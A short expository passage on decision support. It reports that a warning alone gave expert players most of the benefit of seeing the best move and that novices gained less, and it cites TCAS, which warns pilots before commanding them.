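Expertise also affects how much help people need. The warning alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, while novices benefited less. After a warning, an expert can carry through a solution of her own, but she needs time to find it. TCAS warns pilots first and gives a command only when they no longer have time to work out an answer.
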